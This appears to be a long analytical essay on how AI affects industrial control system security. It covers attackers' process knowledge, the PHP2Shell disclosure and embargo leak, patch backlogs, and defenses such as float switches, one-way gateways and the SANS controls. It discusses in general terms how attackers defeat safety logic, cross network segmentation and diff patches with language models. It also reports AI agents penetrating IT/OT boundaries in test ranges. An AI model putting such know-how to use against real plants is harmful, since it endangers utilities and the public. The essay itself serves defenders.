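Process knowledge is really several abilities, and the evidence that AI has them varies a lot.

| Part | In the imaginary town | Public evidence that AI can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying equipment | Recognizing that one machine on the network is the pump's PLC | Strong: Claude picked out the industrial gateway in Monterrey without being asked to look for one |
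| Interpreting the process | Working out which stored number is the stop level | Moderate: Booz Allen's models worked out a robotic arm's limits of movement in a laboratory |
| Predicting physical effects | Knowing what would burn out the pump, and how soon | Weak: Moyal suspects that AI helped at the food plant |
| Defeating protections | Finding out about the float switch and getting around it | None for an independent safety system |

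AI most clearly helps with identifying equipment. A model can recognize a product from its name or login page, find the manual and explain what the device does. ZionSiphon's author would not have had this help, because the malware had to recognize a plant from names that someone had made up in advance.

Claroty's quick repeat of its own refrigeration research suggests that models can also interpret a process if they get enough information about it. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers has moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on its own servers, so it may be getting similar help. The group has also expanded from one manufacturer's equipment to several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). A model would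 be good at helping the group learn an unfamiliar manufacturer's controllers, but the group could also have learned them without AI.

There is much less evidence that AI can predict physical effects. A model can explain in general terms why pumps overheat or compressors fail, because textbooks cover this. Predicting what a command will do to a particular pump also requires knowing its size, age, bearing condition and any recent modifications. No published test has had a model plan damage to a real machine and then checked whether its prediction was right. Claude destroyed Forescout's PLC because it failed to predict what its own program would do.

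Attackers have defeated some protections without any known help from AI. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers tampered with safety logic in controllers and weakened alarms. The intruders could already command the equipment that stored this logic. Even if a model identified the town's float switch from a stolen drawing, it could not disconnect the switch, though it could suggest draining the tank instead.

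### Will private documents and costly mistakes hold attackers back?

Much of what an attacker needs is in documents that were never public, such as wiring diagrams and records of what each value in a controller means. Without these documents, a model can produce false details, such as the fictional files in ZionSiphon. Dragos estimates that a working version of ZionSiphon would take months of research into desalination and the chosen plant, and probably an intrusion at the plant to collect information.

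AI could cut those months considerably. An intruder who has taken over an office network can often steal the drawings, and the Iranian-affiliated group copied project files directly from controllers. A person might need weeks to make sense of thousands of pages in an unfamiliar field, while a model can read them in hours. Keeping the documents private is therefore good protection against outsiders, but it becomes much weaker once an attacker has been inside the company.

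Kaspersky has a more speculative worry, according to Help Net Security. Industrial companies are asking public AI models for help with their equipment, and Kaspersky expects the information they share to be used against them eventually. That could happen only if an AI company trained a model on those conversations and the model then reproduced the details for a stranger. Business contracts often rule out such training. An employee who pastes a wiring diagram into a personal account has less protection, but a thief would get a complete and accurate copy by stealing the diagram from the company's server.

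Mistakes are a more reliable obstacle for an attacker who needs to stay hidden. One error exposed Triton after years of work, and an AI agent that learns by trial and error would make many. A model might reduce errors by reading the manual more carefully than a person would, but models also make things up, as ZionSiphon illustrates, and an attacker without industrial experience may not notice. A destructive mistake would still serve an attacker who wants a compressor to fail and doesn't care which one or when.

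The barrier is therefore lowest for mass-produced equipment with an obvious way to do harm, such as a shop freezer, and AI probably lowers it further by explaining the controls. The barrier remains much higher at a one-of-a-kind chemical plant with independent safety systems, where an attacker would have to get all four parts right.

### If anyone can find a software flaw

Aybars Tuncdogan expects knowledge of physical processes to become more valuable to attackers as AI makes software flaws easier to find. He makes this argument in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. When automated hacking tools became widely available in the 2000s, both attackers and defenders adopted them, and skilled people kept an advantage in the work the tools couldn't do. If both sides now use comparable AI to find flaws,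 Tuncdogan thinks the advantage will move to niche skills, attacks on physical systems, and insiders.

This seems right for the next year or so, because AI's abilities to predict physical effects and defeat protections have the least evidence behind them. It is less certain after that, because working out what a chemical plant must never do is somewhat like working out what a program must never do, which newer Claude models do much better than older ones. However, a model can read all of a program's code, whereas much about a plant is not written down anywhere.

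The process knowledge argument tends to leave out the danger from insiders, which Tuncdogan mentions. It rests on the assumption that attackers have computer skills but lack engineering knowledge, and some people have the opposite problem. The intruder who spilled sewage at Maroochy already knew the pumping stations because he had worked for the company that installed the control equipment. A resentful engineer today may know exactly what would burn out a pump but not how to get past a remote access gateway. An AI agent could help with the gateway without knowing anything about pumps.

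## What happens when flaws are found faster than industrial systems can be repaired?

When an AI system finds a flaw in the town's remote access gateway, the gateway stays vulnerable until someone writes a repair and the town installs it. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but it can't make a chemical plant shut down for maintenance more often, so the number of known flaws waiting for repair will probably grow.

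### From a private report to a repaired router

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites, and some industrial devices use it for the web pages where engineers change settings. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could exploit a flaw in PHP's memory handling to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Both had used AI tools. This flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell.

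Coordinated disclosure usually follows such a report. The finder tells the maker privately, and they agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep quiet while the maker prepares a repair. The maker then publishes the repair with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected products. The embargo is an informal promise. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) warns that the standard form for private reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has no field for a disclosure date.

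The PHP team released its repair on October 21, ten weeks after the reports. That was enough for website operators. But Phoenix Contact, a German maker of industrial equipment, builds PHP into several devices, including routers that outside engineers use to connect to plants. The town's gateway could be one of them. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Phoenix Contact routers and network devices have PHP flaws* (2026) reported the advisory for these devices on December 2, six weeks after PHP's repair.

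The town's engineer can't install the new PHP version herself. As ilSoftware.it's *Hai aggiornato PHP?* (2026) explains, PHP is part of the device's firmware, which also contains the maker's own programs. The maker has to apply the repair to whatever old version of PHP it uses, check that everything still works together and distribute new firmware. The engineer then has to find out that she owns such a router, try the firmware on a spare and choose a quiet night for the restart.

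An office might install a software update overnight, but an industrial controller takes longer to update because restarting it can interrupt the process it runs. Suppose a plant needs two months to test an update and shuts down for maintenance once a year. If updates arrive at random times, a tested update waits six months on average for the next shutdown, so the plant installs it about eight months after the maker releases it.

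### What the figures on repair times measure

*Three years and counting* (2026), a press release from Holm Security, reports that the typical critical flaw still open in industrial environments became public more than three years ago. Holm Security blames rare maintenance windows and vendors' certification rules, which can restrict what a plant may change. The company sells vulnerability management and gave no sample size.

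Readers can also easily mistake its figure for a repair time. A survey of open flaws mostly counts those that take a long time to fix, because plants have already repaired the others. Suppose plants fix 90% of flaws in a month and leave the other 10% open for ten years. The average repair then takes about 13 months, but the typical open flaw is more than four and a half years old.

Other surveys measure intentions. In Onyxia Cyber's *Only 31% of Critical Infrastructure Orgs Prioritize Patching Within 3 Days*, 31.3% of critical infrastructure organizations aimed to resolve critical flaws within three days, compared with 69% of technology organizations. The security company did not report how many met the target.

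*Launched* (2026), which introduces the annual report of the industrial security company Dragos, found that 25% of the advisories Dragos reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. In several investigations, Dragos told a manufacturer that attackers were already exploiting a flaw and then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure.

Dragos (2026) considered 3% of the year's flaws urgent and thought that 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protective measure. The remaining 27% did not justify any repair effort (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). A long repair time is therefore often reasonable, provided the plant has correctly identified the urgent flaws. Dragos also found that a quarter of the severity scores in public databases were wrong, so identifying those flaws isn't easy.

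Urgent flaws leave little time for repair. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites a median of 24 days in 2025 between the disclosure of a flaw and the appearance of a public exploit. A plant with a yearly shutdown would still be testing the update at that point.

### Flaws that nobody will repair

The discontinued wireless access point in Forescout's study had seven device-specific flaws, including administrator passwords that the owner can't change, according to Help Net Security. Its maker no longer exists, so nobody will write new firmware. The problem would be much larger if a major supplier failed. In a SANS Institute survey of 696 practitioners, 58% expected their operations to be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% thought they could continue indefinitely, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026).

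More often, the maker still exists but has stopped supporting an old product. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) covers a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 42% of whom named old equipment that they can't patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk. A plant may keep such a machine for another decade because it still does its job.

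Weaknesses in industrial protocols are even harder to remove. If a PLC obeys any correctly formed command, both it and the machine that sends its commands need a new protocol. Suppose the town converts its thirty pumping sites one at a time. Its central server has to keep sending unsigned commands to the unconverted sites, and each of those sites will obey an attacker's commands until it is converted. This weakness may not appear on any list of flaws awaiting repair, because the equipment works as its makers intended.

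In all these cases, the owner can only isolate the equipment or replace it.

### A simple model of the backlog

In a steady state, the number of known unfixed flaws equals the discovery rate times the average repair time. Similarly, if a hospital ward admits two patients a day and each stays five days on average, about ten beds are full at any time. The figures in this table are invented.

| Flaws discovered per year | Average repair time | Known unfixed flaws |
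|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| 50 | 6 months | 25 |
| 10 | 2 years | 20 |
| 50 | 2 years | 100 |

AI directly raises the number of flaws found, shown in the first column. If that number rose fivefold, an office that repairs its software in six months would go from 5 open flaws to 25, while a plant that needs two years would go from 20 to 100. The plant would then have 75 more open flaws than the office.

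The plant's backlog would take two years to reach 100 open flaws. If every repair takes exactly two years, the plant has only 40 six months after the discovery rate jumps, because it is still closing flaws from the slower period. The strongest flaw-finding models appeared only in 2026, so current backlogs probably understate the effect of AI.

A small share of flaws that nobody repairs can make up much of the backlog. Suppose 5 of the 50 flaws found each year stay open until the plant replaces the equipment 15 years later, while the other 45 stay open for two years each. The backlog would eventually reach 165 open flaws, with 75 from the first group and 90 from the second. A tenth of the discoveries would then account for almost half of the backlog.

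The backlog of unrepaired flaws may also keep growing. If a maker's engineers can repair 30 flaws a year but receive 50 valid reports a year, their queue grows by 20 every year. Plants can keep up more easily because they can install many repairs at once. One firmware update might fix 30 flaws in one shutdown, so a fivefold rise in discoveries need not mean five times as many shutdowns. More discoveries may therefore strain the makers' engineers more than the plants' maintenance schedules.

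### Why a hundred open flaws may matter less than one

The model counts every flaw equally, but attackers use very few of them. *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), from the industrial security company EmberOT, examined 2,203 industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025 with high or critical severity scores. EmberOT could confirm that someone had turned 29 of them (1.3%) into working attacks. At that rate, a plant with 100 open flaws would have one or two that attackers have used.

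That rate comes from a period when an expert usually needed days or weeks to write an exploit. Attackers had to choose which flaws were worth the effort, and industrial ones seldom were. If an AI agent can write an exploit in two hours, as in Calif's work on Java, many more of the 2,203 could be worth trying. The 1.3% rate is reasonable for the past but may be too low for the future.

The danger of a flaw also depends on how exposed the device is. An easily exploitable flaw in a PLC behind a one-way gateway is less dangerous than one that is harder to exploit in a router that anyone on the internet can reach, although each would add one to the model's count of flaws.

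A plant's count of known flaws also omits those that only an attacker knows about. According to RUSI, the American research organization RAND found that exploits for unknown flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. When a defender finds such a flaw, the count rises even though the plant's equipment hasn't changed. A growing backlog can therefore be a sign that defenders are catching up.

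Publishing a repair shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the maker changed. In November, Google reported that hackers were using language models to do this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). For a plant that is slow to install repairs, a flaw may therefore be most dangerous just after the maker releases the fix.

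### One component in hundreds of products

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its own product, it can release the fix and disclose the flaw at the same time. When the flaw is in a shared component such as PHP or a TCP/IP stack, attackers can start studying the fix as soon as the component's developers publish it, while every company that built the component into a product still has to prepare its own update.

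The day after the PHP repair, Cisco was still checking whether any of 31 products and services were vulnerable. Palo Alto Networks knew that every version of its firewall software was vulnerable but had not yet released a fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). Five days after the repair, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB had confirmed the flaws in some of their products. By November 4, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre had listed 948 products that might contain the flaws and classed 215 of them as vulnerable and 185 as already fixed, according to ilSoftware.it.

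Attackers took advantage of the gap in a campaign described by ilSoftware.it, using PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to take over 25 Palo Alto Networks systems. From there, they reached an internal management server and tried to attack Active Directory, the Windows account system. A firewall flaw can therefore weaken the protection of equipment that doesn't contain PHP.

The Forescout flaws may follow a similar course. Makers other than Siemens are still investigating, and Forescout is withholding the names of three stacks while disclosure continues. Supply chains can add further delay. If a stack's developer, a communication module maker and a controller maker each take two months, one after another, the plant waits six months before it can start testing the update.

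### The PHP leak

PHP's developers had noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem. They considered several solutions, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to crash a server, and a third required changes to many add-ons written by other people. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. Because nobody had a working attack, the repair was easy to put off. The PHP Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure". According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

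AI both helped and burdened this small team. The reports of August 11 proved that the flaw was exploitable, which finally made repairing it the top priority. But the growth of AI-assisted research also brought many other reports. The team published 15 confirmed flaws between July 1 and late October, and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

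The team planned to release the repair on October 22. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the two flaws' catalog numbers began circulating online on October 20, without technical details but with an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation brought the release forward by one day. It didn't release the repair immediately because PHP's distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after the company deleted it.

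Chainguard, a software company that had received the repair in confidence, then released it early to its customers. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), the Foundation said this let attackers analyze the repair before other users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Cloudflare did see thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, but Chainguard's early release may have prompted them.

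Attempted attacks soon numbered in the millions, but about three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Some experts thought the threat had been overblown, because exploiting the flaws on a live server was harder than demonstrating the attack. An attacker had to know the exact PHP version, for example.

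For a plant, the leak was probably a minor part of the problem. It brought the release forward by one day, while the notice for the Phoenix Contact routers took another six weeks. Even ordinary web servers were slow to update. Tom's Hardware reports an initial estimate of 45.7 million vulnerable installations and a later one of about 29 million. The true total is unknown. The later figure may be too high because some repairs don't change the version number, or too low because many servers hide their version. Forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), expects that many copies of PHP inside other products will never be repaired.

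### The cost of hurrying

The US National Security Agency lost an internal classified network on November 17, during what it said was scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that repairs following the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected.

The NSA outage is the only one of several that month that the evidence links to hurried patching, although people online were quick to connect them. Microsoft's email failure on November 11 came partly from a defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer, well before the PHP alert. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country, and Protos' *LIVE* (2026) identifies a contractor's router as the main suspected cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its outage. These cases show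 that routine changes and old equipment can stop important services, but they provide little evidence about the danger of patching in a hurry.

One confirmed case is still relevant to plants, because a controller that fails to restart can stop production. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey put the average cost of unplanned downtime at $288,563 an hour. If an untested update has a 1% chance of stopping a plant for ten hours, its expected cost is about $29,000, and 50 such updates a year, installed separately, would have an expected cost of more than $1.4 million. The survey respondents are large operators. A small waterworks would lose far less money, but its customers might lose their water. Testing updates first reduces the expected cost but delays their installation.

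Updates can also carry an attack into a plant. Engineers often bring them to isolated networks on USB drives and laptops. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 24% of respondents to a SANS survey named such devices as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier. A plant that updates more often will have to check these devices more often.

### Will old flaws run out, or will repairs fall behind?

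The hopeful view is that old software contains a finite number of flaws, and defenders can now find them cheaply. If each new generation of tools found 40% of the remaining flaws and makers repaired them all, only about 8% would be left after five generations. Makers could also check new code before selling it, so that fewer flaws reached customers. The Vanguard USA reports that security expert Jake Williams expects more old bugs to surface, but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". In a commentary for RUSI, Tuncdogan likewise argues that the danger is greatest during the transition, before defenders have adopted the same tools as attackers.

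PHP2Shell gives some reason to doubt that the supply of flaws will run out soon. People had known about the underlying problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it. A researcher at Wiz, a security company that also studied the flaws, said that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". Better models may keep finding ways to exploit bugs that once seemed harmless. Two days after the repair, the PHP project also disclosed a related flaw that remained in the repaired versions, although only an unusual configuration exposes it. Programmers will also keep writing new code, some of it faster than before because of AI.

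Repair may remain the bottleneck however many flaws AI finds. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. AI could catch up at repair. OpenSSL has already accepted some AI-written patches, and a model that can write an exploit can also help test whether a repair stops it. But the PHP team had most difficulty choosing which programs to break, while the main difficulty for a plant is finding a time to stop. Better code-writing models don't remove either problem, though they could make testing faster.

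Both views may be right about different systems. A browser maker that finds a flaw can have a repair on most users' computers within days or weeks, so easier discovery should make browsers safer. A flaw found in a controller's network stack could leave the controller exposed for years, and attackers would know where to look. In industry, the balance between attackers and defenders depends less on which side has the better AI model than on how quickly owners replace equipment they can't update. Industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years or more, so much of what is running today will still be in use after several more generations of AI models.

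## Which defenses still protect an industrial site?

The float switch in the imaginary town's tank prevents an overflow whether the intruder used a default password or a zero-day that an AI agent found that morning. A patch protects only against a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. As AI makes unknown flaws easier to find, defenses that work without anyone knowing the attack in advance gain the most value.

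Most of these defenses are old. Infosecurity Magazine reports that after the Astra models broke into Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the tools and standards for resisting AI-powered attacks already exist and only the urgency is new. The NCSC's incident records fit that view so far, as techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

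### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It starts by assuming that a skilled attacker who targets a network will get in. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) also assume that the attacker holds every password, understands the process, and can obtain the necessary equipment and engineers. These assumptions look prudent now, though they may have seemed excessive in 2020, because AI makes access easier and may supply some of the knowledge. A plan that already assumes the attacker has both access and knowledge doesn't need rewriting each time a better AI model comes out.

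The method has four phases:

1. Managers and engineers agree on what they could least afford, such as a power outage that costs over $1 million to repair. They list events that would cause it, discard those that no computer could bring about, and score the rest for severity.
2. They map every system the event depends on and look for "unverified trust", such as a PLC that obeys commands from anyone.
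3. They plan the attack on paper, including the drawings and equipment an attacker would need. Someone trying to obtain those drawings may then be an early sign of an attack.
4. They look for a change that makes the event impossible to cause by computer, which Freeman and colleagues call a protection. If they can't find one, they settle for mitigations, which help people detect an attack, respond to it or recover.

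Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank protected by a separate float switch that disconnects the pump, and the town has the same setup.

A limit stored in software is much weaker than a physical one. Many motors vibrate dangerously at a certain speed, and the drive that controls the motor stores that speed as one to skip. The researcher Reid Wightman found that an attacker could often rewrite this setting. Safety controllers can have the same weakness, and a safety system is not independent if someone can reprogram it from the control network. The attackers who used AI-written scripts against Siemens equipment had some safety controllers on their target list.

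Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) pays little attention to how likely an attack is, so a company could spend heavily on preventing a disaster that no attacker would try to cause. It also takes a lot of expert time. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), its own full engagements go to organizations whose services are highly critical to national security.

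### Two floats and thirty pumps

The town's float switch, at 5.6 meters, does nothing if an intruder stops the pump and lets the tank drain. Suppose the engineer adds a second float at 1.5 meters that starts the pump through its own wire. She also adds a relay that, once either float has acted, keeps the pump on or off until the water reaches the other float. The PLC normally keeps the water between 2 and 5 meters, where neither float acts.

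If an intruder now stops the pump with the water at 3 meters, the level reaches the lower float five hours later and the pump starts anyway. The level then swings between 1.5 and 5.6 meters, taking about seven hours to rise and almost fourteen to fall. The town has water however long the PLC takes to repair, even if the intruder used a zero-day.

The second float could start the pump while someone was repairing it, so the engineer also needs a power switch that she can lock in the off position. Freeman and colleagues recommend a careful review before any such change, since new designs can add risks. The floats also wouldn't stop an intruder from switching the pump on and off until the motor burned out. To prevent that, she would need a timer that enforces a rest between starts.

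The second float is most valuable when an intruder attacks all thirty pumping sites at once. Suppose no site has a second float, every tank is at 3 meters and every pump stops. The operator notices after three hours and twenty minutes, when the levels fall below 2 meters and no pump starts. The tanks will be empty six hours and forty minutes later. If a technician needs an hour to reach each site and run its pump by hand, each technician can keep six tanks from emptying, so the town needs five technicians, and many towns would have only one or two.

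Whether manual operation can protect a site also depends on the process. A person can run a water pump, but Freeman and colleagues point out that operators automated some systems because people can't react fast enough. Voltage regulation at a power station is probably one of those systems.

### One-way links

A unidirectional gateway is also a physical limit. A typical one has a light source on the plant's side and a light sensor on the office's side, with no hardware to carry a signal back, so even an attacker with a zero-day in the office's software can't send anything to the plant through it. The gateway protects only that connection, and a forgotten modem or an infected USB drive can bypass it.

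Few plants can put a one-way gateway on every connection. Lee and Conway argue in *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* (SANS Institute, 2022) that complete isolation is unrealistic almost everywhere outside nuclear power, because modern plants need to exchange too much data. They consider one-way links a good fit for jobs like monitoring a gas turbine remotely, where people outside the plant only need to read data. The US agencies that warned about the Siemens controllers also recommend one-way gateways, where appropriate, for the link to a plant's historian, the database that stores its past readings.

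The town could send its daily pumping figures out this way and keep the remote access gateway unplugged until the engineer needed it. She would have to phone someone to plug it in, but an intruder could use it for only a few hours a month.

### The five SANS controls

Lee and Conway chose their five controls by studying real attacks on industrial companies. They meant them as a minimum, in order of priority.

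| Control | What it involves | In the imaginary town |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response plan | Choosing attack scenarios, rehearsing them and deciding who does what | A rehearsal in which all thirty pumps stop |
| Defensible architecture | Few routes between networks, a list of key equipment, and records of traffic | One monitored route from the town hall to the control network |
| Network monitoring | Tools that can interpret industrial protocols | An alert when any computer except the engineer's changes a set point |
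| Secure remote access | A list of every way in, a second login check, and a means of cutting the connection | Removal of the modem that an installer left behind |
| Risk-based vulnerability management | Repairing, shielding or watching each flaw according to what an attacker could do with it | A quick patch for the gateway, and a later one for the PLC |

Lee and Conway put the response plan first because they think a company can't decide what to record or where to place its firewalls until it knows which attacks it is preparing for. They suggest two or three scenarios based on real incidents and one based on the worst physical outcome, which makes the approach compatible with CCE.

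They also think the industry relies too much on prevention. By their estimate, 60% to 95% of the guidance in the best-known security frameworks concerns prevention, and many organizations spend as little as 5% of their resources on detecting attacks, responding and recovering. Lee runs Dragos, so this argument favors his company, but it is sound when attackers can find new flaws easily, because some attackers will get past the preventive measures.

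### Fewer ways in

An exploit works only if the attacker can deliver it to the device. Taking a PLC off the internet therefore stops outsiders from exploiting its flaws, whether known or unknown, unless they first get into a network that can reach it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites NCSC figures showing that 88% of incidents at large organizations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. Removing unneeded connections reduces at least the risk from public-facing applications and remote services.

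NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend that owners of the Siemens controllers list every controller, block the controllers' protocol at the outer firewall, and put a buffer zone between the office and plant networks. The agencies also recommend setting passwords and write protection, switching off unused web pages and protocols, and allowing only approved engineering computers to program the controllers. Owners can take all of these steps without knowing which flaw attackers will use next, though a flaw in the password check could let attackers bypass the password.

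Segmentation is less certain because firewalls and gateways are also software and can have exploitable flaws. Suppose an AI agent has a 50% chance of getting past each of three firewalls between the town hall and the pump. If the firewalls fail independently, its chance of passing all three is 12.5%. If they are all the same product, one exploit may open all of them, which would raise the chance back to 50%. Using different products helps, but the engineer then has three products to learn and update.

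Evidence that segmentation stops AI agents has quickly become outdated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) noted in April that Claude Mythos Preview frequently failed to progress in tests with a boundary between IT and OT. A newer version completed AISI's Cooling Tower range the next month, and in October Booz Allen's models crossed from a corporate network into production. Firewalls still delayed them, which is useful if a plant's staff are monitoring the network.

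Remote access deserves particular care because it can lead straight to the plant. Lee and Conway observe that attackers can now often bypass a company's office network by using the connections of its equipment makers and maintenance contractors. A second login check helps, but owners also have to remove old routes when they add better ones. The intruders who attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 used a remote connection that the company had stopped using but never shut down.

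### Watching for the wrong command

Many security tools look for the signatures of known attacks, and a new exploit has no signature. Monitoring can still work in a plant because the network traffic there is repetitive. The town's server reads the same values from the same PLCs all day, so an unfamiliar computer that changes a stop level stands out, however the attacker got in.

The US agencies recommend alerts for this kind of behavior, such as connections from computers that aren't used for engineering, or changes outside maintenance hours. Lee and Conway think similar monitoring might have exposed the intruders behind Triton at the Saudi petrochemical plant. Their activity would have differed from normal traffic and had no approved work order, even if it matched no known signature. An intruder who takes over the engineer's computer and works during the day is much harder to spot. The town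 would have to compare each change with her record of planned work.

Detection helps only if people can act in time. If an alert goes out when someone raises the stop level, the town has five hours before the tank overflows, but an operator may have only seconds to stop a robotic arm. Even an incomplete response can be enough. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that found intruders in its office network months before the blackouts of December 2015. The company failed to remove them, but its efforts may have disrupted them enough to spare it from the attack. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything beforehand.

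Plants also respond to attacks differently from offices. IT staff usually try to isolate infected machines and remove the intruder, while plant staff often need to keep the process running during the attack and learn the cause before they trust the equipment again. Lee and Conway describe a power producer whose gas turbine, down for maintenance, started when nobody had told it to. Investigators traced the command to a new, very bright touchscreen, where a moth had landed on the start control. Without network traffic records, the staff might have spent weeks looking for a hacker.

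### Patches within hours?

After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organizations to fix flaws "within hours, not days". Diario TI reports that this advice applies to systems that have to stay exposed to the internet. Following it for every system would be reckless at a plant that needs two months to test an update and shuts down once a year. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC also recommends replacing or disconnecting exposed systems that their owners can't patch or monitor, and assuming in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

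The US agencies tell owners of Siemens controllers to test every update before installing it, install critical patches as soon as possible, and start with controllers that face the internet or sit in the buffer zone. Joint advice from several governments follows the same principle, that the most exposed equipment should be the most thoroughly patched. Andrew Ginter, whose employer Waterfall Security sells one-way gateways, highlights this principle in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*.

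In the town, the remote access gateway should therefore be patched the same day, while the PLC can wait. If the engineer keeps a spare gateway, she can test the patch on it and then swap the two. The pump keeps running during the swap because the PLC works without the gateway. This resolves most of the conflict between the NCSC's advice and normal practice in plants, if a patch exists. After PHP2Shell, the owners of some industrial routers waited six weeks for one. The town could unplug its gateway for that long and send someone to the pump when necessary, but a plant that depends on outside engineers might find six weeks very expensive.

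Most other flaws can wait. Lee and Conway note that owners can often watch for attacks on these flaws or switch off the features that contain them in the meantime.

Owners have to know about the flaw first, though. The PIPEDREAM malware exploited a software component inside hundreds of PLC products, but only a few of the makers disclosed the problem. Lee and Conway suggest that owners check for themselves using a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. These lists will become more useful if AI keeps finding flaws in shared components. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC warns organizations to prepare for many urgent updates in quick succession.

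### AI on the defending side

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three ways AI can help defenders: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The evidence is best for strengthening systems, at least outside industry. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two British pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in government systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a project called DROMOS, in which AI found hundreds of potential issues in government code.

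Those are counts of potential flaws, and neither project involved an industrial plant. Makers of industrial products can use AI in the same way. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026) describes how the company tested frontier models against its own monitoring platform. It makes sense to test monitoring tools this way, because a flaw in one could give an intruder a view of the whole control network.

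A plant's owner may benefit more from using AI to check settings than to check code. A model that has the town's drawings can compare them with the PLC's program and flag errors such as a 7-meter stop level for a 6-meter tank. This would be easy to try on a copy of the program, where a mistake by the model does no harm.

In one encouraging industrial trial of attack rehearsal, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to reconstruct attacks on a model water plant in hours instead of weeks. Britain is also expanding rehearsals run by people. In November, its National Cyber Security Centre launched a scheme that vets companies that run realistic simulated attacks on critical organizations.

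There is much less evidence for AI monitoring of industrial networks. The British pilots also detected potential threats, but on government systems. A model might be good at explaining an unusual command to a tired operator, and researchers should test this.

### Why automatic response is riskier in a plant

An attack that takes minutes leaves little time for a person to respond, but letting software respond on its own is riskier in a plant than in an office. If the software wrongly disconnects an office laptop, someone loses an hour's work, whereas blocking the wrong command in a plant could stop a pump or leave a valve open. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in such places "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself".

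Even a very accurate detection system would raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 commands a day and wrongly flags one of them. If a real attack comes once in ten years, a system that stopped the process at every alarm would stop it about 3,650 times in that period because of false alarms. An attacker who learned of the system could also trigger it deliberately, causing a shutdown without commanding a controller.

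Language models add to the problem because their mistakes are hard to predict. In December 2025, nine government agencies, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the agencies want staff trained to question an AI system's output. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal says in the same article that the guidance urges caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions.

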